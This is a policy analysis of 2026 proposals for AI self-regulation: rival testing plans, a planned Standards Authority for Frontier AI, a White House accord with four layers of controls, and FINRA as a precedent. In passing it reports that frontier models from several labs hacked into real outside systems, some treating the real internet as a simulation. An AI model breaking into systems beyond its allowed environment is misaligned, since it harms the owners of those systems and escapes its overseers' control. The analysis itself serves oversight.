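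Amodei would also accept private testers that the government authorises and inspects, although press accounts often describe his plan as a federal testing agency. He differs from Hassabis mainly on who makes the final decision and when the tests become mandatory. The drawback of Amodei's plan is that Congress would have to pass a law first, and he begins his essay by complaining about how slowly legislatures move.

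Sacks attacked this approach in August, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long waits. He predicted queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China, which he said would not adopt the same limits, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The same queue could form at a private body once its reviews became mandatory. Higher salaries and a larger computing budget might shorten it, which is an advantage of the Hassabis plan.

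OpenAI preferred to strengthen the government's existing testing office, CAISI. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. If it missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also replace state laws on the same frontier risks.

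Under Amodei's plan, the government could stop the release of the imagined model with the biological flaw from the day the law took effect. Under OpenAI's plan, the lab could release it despite CAISI's advice, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Hassabis asks for less than that in his voluntary phase.

| | Hassabis | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Those that reach benchmark scores set by the body | Those above a threshold of computing power | The most capable, by thresholds still to be set |
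| Who tests them | An industry-funded body, with federal help on national security | A government agency or authorised private testers | CAISI |
| When testing becomes mandatory | Once the tests prove effective | From the start | Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity |
| Who can stop a release | The body, in the mandatory phase | The government | Nobody |

OpenAI's plan depends heavily on CAISI's condition. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that because of the deadline, the requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to test every frontier model in time. CAISI's troubles that summer made this capacity doubtful. Khan also warns that Congress could cancel state laws before the federal tests exist, leaving neither in place for a period.

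Another weakness in the blueprint became clearer in July. Its proposed requirement that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models" might not have covered OpenAI's own Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing.

Axios reported that Altman also wanted a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies. In a later statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation and for shared "safety bars" that would determine when development should slow or stop. This brought OpenAI closer to Hassabis on slowdowns, although it wanted governments to set the limits.

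### The White House proposal

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, according to the version of the story in Claims Journal. Trump had not yet seen it. The body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and both technology companies and Wall Street firms would help set its safety standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, while the labs wanted more predictable treatment. Officials had not decided what the tests would cover, who would pay or exactly what the SEC would do.

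Bessent and Wiles were already involved in AI policy. Trump's order of 2 June put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for AI cyber threats and gave Wiles a role in designating which models the government would examine, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Trump had shelved the order in May, then signed a version that cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30, according to University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Later in the summer, officials drafted a separate order to create a self-regulator.

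The SEC was an obvious candidate to supervise the body because it already supervises FINRA. Thomas notes that Congress has also used supervised self-regulators for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, so Kahn overstates the case when he writes that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. Thomas credits the SEC with more experience of supervising self-regulators than any other agency, but says it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He would build the supervising agency around CAISI's staff instead. Google's June paper had suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy departments.

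An executive order could not have put the whole Hassabis plan into effect. Thomas argues that only Congress can make membership mandatory and the body's rules binding. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act, which allows some cooperation between competitors. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the body's standards. So the White House could have started the voluntary phase, but Bengio's roadmap would have needed Congress to act.

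In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials' draft of an executive order had circulated inside the administration in the preceding weeks. The draft called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models. By then progress had stalled, and the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to Hess (2026) in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

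Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Chinese newswire 财联社, summarizing the press coverage in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), adds that the AI industry had not reached a consensus and that the government's priorities had shifted.

On the day of the Bloomberg report, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American systems. The release helped set off a fall in AI shares, and officials sped up their work on clearer rules for the industry. But Sacks said the model was the result of America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI.

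Some conservatives also distrusted self-regulators in principle. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supported the plan in September but acknowledged that a year earlier the Examiner had published an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as private organizations that exercise government power without accountability. Two weeks later, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. Later that month, the press reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been meeting as a working group since July, planned to set up a standards body without government oversight.

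## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The three companies provisionally named their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. The Authority would set common safety and security standards for companies that build the most advanced models. Its founders took FINRA as their model, as Hassabis had, but the Authority would not answer to any public agency.

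### What OpenAI confirmed

The researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", when Dario Amodei called on 12 September for slower development and for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. A day later The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs had already been discussing such a body. The talks went back to Hassabis's July essay, as Rubio-Licht noted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), although the timing of the news made the plan look like a reaction to that week's events.

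On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also confirmed on the record that the company had spent several weeks talking to the other two about coordinating on safety, 财联社 reported.

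Unnamed sources told The Information almost everything else, including the Authority's name, timetable, functions and independence from government, and the candidates to lead it. OpenAI's statement came nine days before these details appeared, so it does not confirm them. Stan repeated them for The Next Web but said the site had not verified the report.

The same sources say the White House pushed for industry standards. After its own draft order for a regulator stalled, it told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on them before the government stepped in any further, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's story. The administration therefore invited something like the Authority but did not offer to supervise it.

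### The four functions

The Authority's first function would be to support outside testing of models before release. Each lab now decides whom to invite and on what terms, so a clean result may mean much less at one lab than at another. A common standard could set how long testers get and whether they have access to the model with its safeguards removed. It could also specify how to run a dangerous test without letting the model reach the internet, guidance the labs badly needed in the summer of 2026.

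The Authority would also choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. 华尔街见闻 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, partly because the definition of a frontier model is still vague. They could come under the standards later if their models crossed the threshold. It would be strange to leave Meta out of the first round, since one of its models was among those that broke into real systems that summer.

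Its second function would be to write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It is still unclear who would receive the reports. If they went only to the Authority, lawmakers would learn only what its members chose to pass on. To catch an incident like the one Anthropic overlooked from January to August, the rules would have to cover accidents during testing and require labs to search their old records.

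The third would be a system for qualifying auditing organisations and individual auditors. This could supply the technical standards and professional body that the Chamber of Commerce's commission found missing in 2023. It would also give the audited companies a say in who may audit them. An auditor that embarrassed a founding lab might later have to renew its qualification with a body run partly by that lab.

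The last function would be to turn the labs' voluntary promises into standards of practice. If a lab has promised to check, before release, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a standard would have to specify which tests count, who runs them, how many attempts the testers get and what result obliges the lab to hold the model back. AI companies already have internal safety systems, as Gadinis points out, so the Authority would have something to build on. But the labs have promised different things, and the easiest standard for all three to accept would be the weakest of their current practices.

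### Who would test the models, and what happens to a lab that fails

The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but part of the group doubted it had the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need. Some members wanted to add their own tests to CAISI's. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work, according to 华尔街见闻.

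PBS News reported in November that CAISI has informal ties to the White House. Those ties have strengthened the case for a second tester, because a lab out of favour with the administration would have good reason to want results from somewhere else. The Authority's tests would have the opposite flaw, because the companies hoping to pass would be paying for them. The Authority would probably do better to leave tests for weapons and hacking to CAISI and write rules on access and timing that labs follow with every tester.

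A pass from the Authority would also be less useful to the labs than the federally backed review they first wanted, because a private certificate would not stop the government from issuing another order like the one Anthropic faced in June.

Enforcement was even less settled. Stan reported in late September that the founders had not set out the Authority's powers. According to 华尔街见闻, they intended it to have more force than the Frontier Model Forum, which has little.

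The founders could bind themselves by contract, for example by agreeing to delay any model that fails a test. Companies that did not sign could ignore the Authority. Expulsion, the usual last resort of a private association, would be hard to use with so few members. An expelled lab could keep releasing models, while the Authority would lose much of its reach and presumably much of its income.

### The search for a chief executive

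The companies reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan was a general partner at a16z and then a senior White House adviser on AI policy from January 2025 to June 2026, according to 财联社. It is unclear whether he wanted the job.

The choice would make sense for the labs because a body with no formal tie to the administration would benefit from a leader who knows the people in it. His background at a16z, which had criticised the large companies' role on the DHS board, might also reassure some of the Authority's likely critics. But he had left the White House only about three months earlier, so the labs could appear to be hiring him for access that the Authority formally lacks.

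For the top posts, the working group also discussed Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and investor David Friedberg. It considered Beth Barnes, who founded and heads METR, as a scientific adviser, along with Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list, and it is unclear from 华尔街见闻's account whether all of them were still being considered.

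The two possible scientific advisers, Barnes and Christiano, know the subject well, but both would have a conflict of interest. Barnes's organisation, METR, investigates labs' models, so she could end up advising on the qualifications that METR would need. Christiano has ties to one of the founding companies and to the agency whose work the Authority might duplicate. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, but the Authority could require advisers to stay out of decisions that affect their own organisations.

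### Cohere's cartel charge

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, objected before the details were public. On 13 September its co-founder and chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

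A cartel ordinarily limits what its members sell. Amodei's call for a slowdown, made the day before, is closer to that than any of the Authority's reported functions. A rule on reporting accidents does not restrict the supply of AI. Even so, the companies might need a law to avoid competition problems, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026).

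Gomez has a stronger case about participation. The founders would choose the tests, and they know better than anyone which tests their own models can pass. 华尔街见闻 reported that some people in the industry also worry that competitors, especially open-source developers, would have little part in writing the standards. New compliance costs could also make it harder for companies to enter the AI market. The OECD had already warned that high fixed costs, scarce computing power and concentrated infrastructure make entry difficult.

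The threshold partly meets this objection, because a small lab below it would have no tests to pay for. OpenAI has also said it hopes to develop common standards with other frontier labs, but neither point gives Cohere a vote. The founders could address the objection by offering other companies board seats before choosing the first benchmarks, when a vote would matter most.

### Zuckerberg's advice to Trump

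Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, advised President Trump against a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). 华尔街见闻 reports that opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stalled the White House's draft order. Both men had commercial reasons to object, since Meta competes with the three labs and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Huang also said that the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science".

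If these reports are right, Zuckerberg's advice may have left Meta worse off. Meta could have taken a complaint about its rivals to a public agency if the body were federally supervised, but under the Authority those rivals would write the standards and nobody above them would hear the complaint. Meta could stay out, but customers and insurers might come to expect the Authority's certificate.

Meta's resistance may also explain why the labs did not give this work to the Frontier Model Forum, where Meta is a member. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set one up in response to public worry about a risk. The Forum's history gives some support to this doubt, since its members were slow to agree even on what information to share, and the Authority's founders had given themselves only a few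 months to settle much harder questions.

### Gates, Clegg and the missing overseer

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. According to Stan, Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it that month at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* also addresses the need to make labs' decisions serve the public interest. This objection would apply even if the Authority's standards were excellent, because its founders could later weaken them without asking anyone.

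The labs can fairly reply that they asked for federal oversight and the government did not provide it. That is a good reason to start without an overseer, but it does little to justify staying that way. The founders could commit in the Authority's charter to accept supervision as soon as Congress or an agency offers it. This would require nothing of them now and would show that they were sincere in asking for oversight.

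The public was also missing from the talks. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions about AI in private, without political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. The complaint fits the Authority well, since its working group had been meeting for about two months before a leak revealed the talks to the public.

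### From October to December

The companies do not appear to have announced a charter, a budget, a leader or a launch by early December, although their target gave them until early 2027. Political conditions favoured them. The White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it a path towards self-regulation that left important questions open.

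Trump called for the industry to police its own safety. Founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week were delighted, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. But they were cheering the lack of federal rules, and many of them might also dislike rules written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The government also moved into two areas the Authority had meant to cover, with October's instruction to report incidents and December's agreement on outside auditors. If the labs hire those auditors on time, they will be in place before the Authority has qualified any. The Authority would then have to either accept the auditors its founders had already chosen or reject them.

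Meanwhile, Amodei, who heads one of the founding companies, was asking for legislation that would go well beyond the Authority's reported functions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the principles he proposed for it. They include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Evaluators would also work inside the labs with employee-level access, so they could observe a model as it is being developed instead of only shortly before release.

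### Would it advise the government?

The Authority would mainly perform one of a commission's three tasks, proposing protective measures, because all four of its functions involve writing standards. It could also find risks, but only if it collected incident reports and test results and hired people to compare them. In the summer's break-ins, for example, Anthropic's models had treated the real internet as part of a simulation. Someone with records from several labs could check whether other companies' models make the same mistake, but the Authority would not have those records if it only told labs how to write their reports.

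The Authority would probably advise the government, although this is not among its reported functions. The White House wanted the industry to agree on standards before it went further, so the Authority's standards would be the obvious starting point for any federal rule. The list of candidates to run the Authority also suggests an advisory role, since two former White House officials and a former secretary of state would be odd choices for a body that only wrote test procedures.

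Lawmakers would find this kind of advice hard to question. A commission normally explains in its report why it chose one measure over another, but a finished standard need not include the options its drafters rejected. Before copying any of the Authority's standards into law, Congress would need to see those options and the test results behind them to tell whether the labs had picked the safest measure or the cheapest.

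## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, five days after details of the labs' planned Authority leaked, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their own models, have outsiders check the monitoring, and put board members in charge of making sure problems get fixed. They also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, which is the closest the accord comes to creating or calling for an industry-run commission.

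The accord's title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, though the term usually means AI far more capable than any human. Trump prefers the term, and on the same day as the accord he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

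### Who signed and who did not

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Sam Altman gave the keynote at its developer conference that day. Some accounts list SpaceX instead of xAI, because SpaceX owns xAI.

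Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Microsoft's chief executive had also endorsed the Hassabis plan two months before the accord. All six signatories are American, so the accord leaves out Canada's Cohere and the Chinese developers whose open models anyone can download.

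Zuckerberg and Huang are the more surprising names, since both had reportedly opposed the administration's draft order for a self-regulator. They probably found the accord easier to accept because it lets each company run its own controls and choose its own auditor, while a self-regulator could have overruled them.

### Four layers of control inside each company

The text fits on one page, with the signatures on a second. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

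- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes the problems they turn up.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
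- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies have long overseen their financial accounts in much the same way. Managers run the controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the accounts and a committee of directors receives the results. But the auditor of a listed American company must also follow published standards, sign an opinion that investors can read and answer to regulators. The accord has no reported equivalent for AI auditors. Without one, a lab could hire a good auditor, limit it to a narrow question and not publish the findings.

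The layers would still have been useful in 2026. A team whose only job was to check Anthropic's detection might have found the company's January break-in before August.

The board committee could matter even more. Under the accord, the people running the controls would report to directors as well as to executives, making it harder for an executive to hide a warning he had ignored. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. How well the committee works depends on its directors. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a director who defied him over a model release could lose the seat.

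### The commission's work that remains undone

The accord does not provide for advising lawmakers, which is one of a commission's three tasks. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but they gave no one the job of recommending which measures, or when. All the reported promises are the companies' own, so the government has no duty to answer any advice they offer.

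Each of the six companies would look for risks in its own models and report them to its own board. If two labs' auditors found the same flaw, neither lab would necessarily learn that the other had it too. An auditor that worked for both might notice the pattern, but its contracts would probably stop it from telling anyone. The federal task force's October instruction to report incidents partly fills this gap.

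The regular meetings would cover some of the work of proposing protective measures. Best practices for dangerous tests, such as the list Anthropic now gives its outside testers, would be an obvious subject. But the meetings have no reported staff, budget or timetable, and the companies don't have to publish what they agree on or why.

### What happens to a company that breaks its word

The accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported. It also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this is not the same as being enforceable.

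Companies might also face penalties in other ways. American law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a lab that advertised an audit it never had could be taken to court. Investors have similar protection, so a company that describes its safety audits in a prospectus would need to describe them accurately. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it signed the accord, and its leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Neither rule would apply to a company that openly withdrew from the accord, or to one that carried out a weak audit and described it honestly.

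The government can also hurt a lab without using the accord, as it did to Anthropic in June with an export-control order. Fear of another such order may be the strongest reason to comply, but it is a poor way to enforce the accord. The administration could punish a critic for a small lapse and overlook a supporter's large one, and the accord has no test for distinguishing small lapses from large ones.

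### The task force and its deadlines

The accord set no dates. Setting them became the job of the administration's AI task force, known officially as the Super Intelligence Force. The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, so he knows how a federally supervised self-regulator works.

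The task force is a government body. Its chair and vice chairs met the six companies on 3 December, along with Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. The two sides agreed on dates for all four layers, and the White House published them that evening. Stan lists them:

| Part of the accord | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
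| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The pledges remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the pact a "nonbinding accord".

The deadlines are in an awkward order. The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to check. Because those standards are internal, each company can write its own, and a lab with modest standards could pass more easily than one with strict standards. The board committees may also meet before the auditors have any findings to report, because there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The promise to "aim to hold" a meeting is also weaker than the others.

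A lab that already works with an outside evaluator could meet the December deadline by signing one more contract. The dates still improve on the September text, because a journalist can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor and the answer will be yes or no. But only the roadmap has to be announced, so the public may have to rely on the companies or the White House for information about the rest. The task force could fix much of this by asking for each auditor's name, the questions it will examine and a date for a public summary.

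### How the accord relates to the labs' own Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord while they were still planning the Authority. The accord and the Authority both involve companies agreeing on safety standards, and both rely on outside auditors. The accord has more members, and it brings Meta, xAI and Nvidia into discussions that the Authority's three founders had so far held only among themselves.

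The Authority could supply much of what the accord lacks. It is meant to qualify auditors, whereas the accord apparently lets each company decide which auditors are qualified. It would also have permanent staff, while the accord's meetings depend on people with other jobs. The simplest arrangement would be for the six companies to agree at their meetings on what they want from a standard and let the Authority draft it, though Meta would probably want a vote in the Authority first.

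The accord may equally make the Authority less urgent. The founders wanted a body partly to make their dealings with the government more predictable, and they now meet the task force directly. Companies that can say they already have an accord, auditors and board committees have less reason to pay for a new organisation that might embarrass them.

Microsoft, which has not signed the accord and is not part of the group planning the Authority, published its own proposals for effective safety standards in October. It is a large customer and distributor of other labs' models, so it has an interest in standards that a buyer can check. It could write those standards into its contracts even without signing the accord.

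### "A start", but of what?

Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Huang made the commercial case that safety earns the trust a new technology needs.

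Zuckerberg, who gave one of the fuller explanations, said the accord aimed to use several layers of auditing and oversight to give Americans and customers confidence that the technology works as its makers intend. He described it as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. Amodei also called it "a start" when speaking to reporters, but he presumably had a different next step in mind. He wanted a binding law, while Zuckerberg had opposed even a standards body, so any text they could both sign was bound to be short.

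The best argument for the accord is that it got all six companies to accept outside auditors and board oversight at the same time, so no lab has to fear that it alone is spending time and money on them. Congress had passed nothing comparable. The accord does not stop Congress from doing so later, and a law requiring these controls would be cheaper to obey for companies that have already built them.

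Critics mostly objected to relying on the companies' goodwill. The internal standards due in January seem to support Wheeler's complaint that the companies define their own oversight. A Newsweek commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that morality is perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms. The remark is a little unfair to individual executives, but a moral promise gets harder to keep when a rival is about to release a better model. Experts in India, which has no company among the signatories, disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough. Countries in that position have more at stake than their absence from the White House suggests, because their citizens use the same models and their governments had no part in setting the terms.

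The timing also invited suspicion, because the signing came five weeks before the midterm elections, when voters were increasingly worried about AI. The News International noted that draft state and federal rules already included controls against hacking and the use of outside auditors. The companies had therefore promised to do voluntarily some of what legislators were preparing to require. That could speed up a law by showing that its requirements are practical, or give opponents a reason to say that no law is needed.

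The administration has sent mixed signals about whether the framework should be binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding, while Trump was telling reporters that AI firms should police themselves. By early December the administration had added dates to the framework but no penalties, and the first date was still more than three weeks away.

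## Finance and electricity: self-regulators under a federal agency

An AI company can leave the White House accord, but American stockbrokers and electricity companies must follow the rules their own industries wrote, because federal agencies back the bodies that enforce them. FINRA polices brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does the same for the companies that run the power grid, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Most plans for an AI self-regulator copy FINRA, but NERC's history may be more useful to the people drafting them, because its standards were voluntary for almost forty years before they became binding.

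### Membership, money and penalties at FINRA

Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. FINRA is a private nonprofit formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers, which dates from 1939, merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered individuals, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

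The SEC registers firms, sets broad policy for the markets and supervises FINRA. Day to day, FINRA examines firms, watches trades for signs of manipulation, tests brokers before they can practise and reviews investors' complaints.

Member firms provide most of FINRA's money. Their main fees depend on their revenue, how many brokers they have and how much they trade. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) forecasts operating revenue of $1.62 billion and operating expenses of $1.22 billion for 2026. FINRA cannot change a fee on its own authority. Its board must approve the change and file it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

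FINRA's income rises with the market. After two strong years, it returned $150 million to its members. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million in fines for 2025, about half that amount. FINRA was also reducing its staff through a voluntary buyout. It considers this good management and points out that its fees, as a share of its members' revenue, are about the lowest in 15 years. FINRA could also have used some of the money to hire more examiners, though a nonprofit should not hoard its members' money.

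FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines, and it does not base anyone's pay on them. Its board must approve each use of fine money, such as for better surveillance systems or investor education. These rules remove the temptation to fine firms for the income, but not the temptation to go easy on the firms that pay its fees.

Public governors hold the majority on FINRA's board. Member firms elect seven of the industry's representatives: three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large firms. Firms also have seats on FINRA's advisory committees, and their employees can help decide some disciplinary cases.

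In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. It barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235 others. It also suspended four firms and expelled one. Because a private body cannot imprison people, FINRA referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

A contested case starts with a complaint from FINRA's enforcement staff and goes to a hearing panel. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. A firm or broker who loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

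### Rule 4111, from draft to enforcement

Rule 4111 covers firms that have a long record of misconduct or employ many brokers with troubled histories. FINRA can label such a firm "restricted", limit its business and make it deposit money in an account it cannot freely draw on. The deposit is required because bad firms often have nothing left by the time customers win claims against them. In *Regulatory Notice 21-34*, FINRA also said it expected the cost of the deposit to change how these firms behave.

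The rule mostly requires counting complaints, and it took about three years to put in place. FINRA published a first version in 2019 and filed the rule with the SEC on 16 November 2020. The SEC (2020) published it for comment less than three weeks later. FINRA amended the text twice, and the SEC approved it in July 2021. The rule took effect on 1 January 2022, and FINRA (2022) set 1 June 2022 as the first date for evaluating firms.

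The label was confidential at first, but FINRA then proposed showing it on BrokerCheck, its public database of firms and brokers. Lawyers for investors called this common sense. Cetera, a brokerage group, warned of an "immediate stigma" that could make a firm more likely to fail, according to FINRA's reply to the comments. That fear is reasonable, but investors might well want to know which firms are at risk of failing. The SEC approved the change, according to the Federal Register, and it took effect in June 2023.

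FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026) describes how the rule works. Each year, FINRA calculates six figures for every member firm. Five are averages per registered person, such as the number of pending complaints against the firm's brokers or of past cases against the firm itself. The sixth is the share of the firm's people who recently worked for a firm that FINRA had expelled. The rule sets thresholds for each figure, which vary with firm size. A firm qualifies if it reaches the thresholds for at least two figures, but pending complaints alone are never enough because they may be unfounded.

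FINRA staff then check the records behind the numbers. A firm that qualifies for the first time has 30 business days to dismiss enough brokers that it no longer qualifies, and it can do this only once. If it still qualifies, FINRA calculates the largest deposit it could demand. Staff start from a range based on the firm's pay and revenue over the last eight quarters. They choose a point in the range by looking at the firm's brokers, supervision and recent examination results, then consider customers' pending and unpaid claims. The firm can argue at a meeting that FINRA counted something wrongly or that the deposit would cause undue hardship. It can then ask for a hearing.

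On 1 June 2025, Spartan Capital had 110 registered people and 12 pending matters against them. That is 0.109 matters per person, more than twice the threshold of 0.05 for a firm its size. The firm also reached the threshold for people from expelled firms, and it had already used its one chance to cut staff. FINRA told the firm in October 2025 that it qualified for restriction, met with it in January 2026, and in February labelled it restricted and set a deposit of $1,851,000.

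Spartan asked for a hearing and, while it was pending, had to set aside no more than a quarter of the sum, or about $463,000. The two sides argued over the two figures for four days in April and May. On 14 July the hearing officer sent the case back to the department that had made the decision. A hearing officer can approve the label, withdraw it or return the case, but cannot lower the deposit. The 2025 evaluation was therefore still unsettled six weeks after the date for the next one.

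FINRA did better in its other contested case that summer. On 29 June a hearing officer approved the label and a $133,000 deposit for a small New York firm, according to FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026). But the firm was already closing, so the label came too late to warn investors. It had applied to withdraw from the business in April, and FINRA had cancelled its registration at the start of June over unpaid fees, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning*. FINRA also expelled the firm and barred its two founders for excessive trading that had cost customers millions of dollars. Rule 4111 can apply to former members, so the deposit might still have helped customers with unpaid claims.

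### How well FINRA polices brokers

The best-known research on broker misconduct relies on records that FINRA publishes. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about 1.2 million advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Their definition of misconduct included penalties from regulators, dismissals over alleged wrongdoing and customer complaints that ended in a payment. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and the share was above 15% at some of the largest firms.

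Financial advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but other firms undid much of that punishment by hiring them. Of those who lost their jobs, 44% found another in the industry within a year, often at a firm where misconduct was already common.

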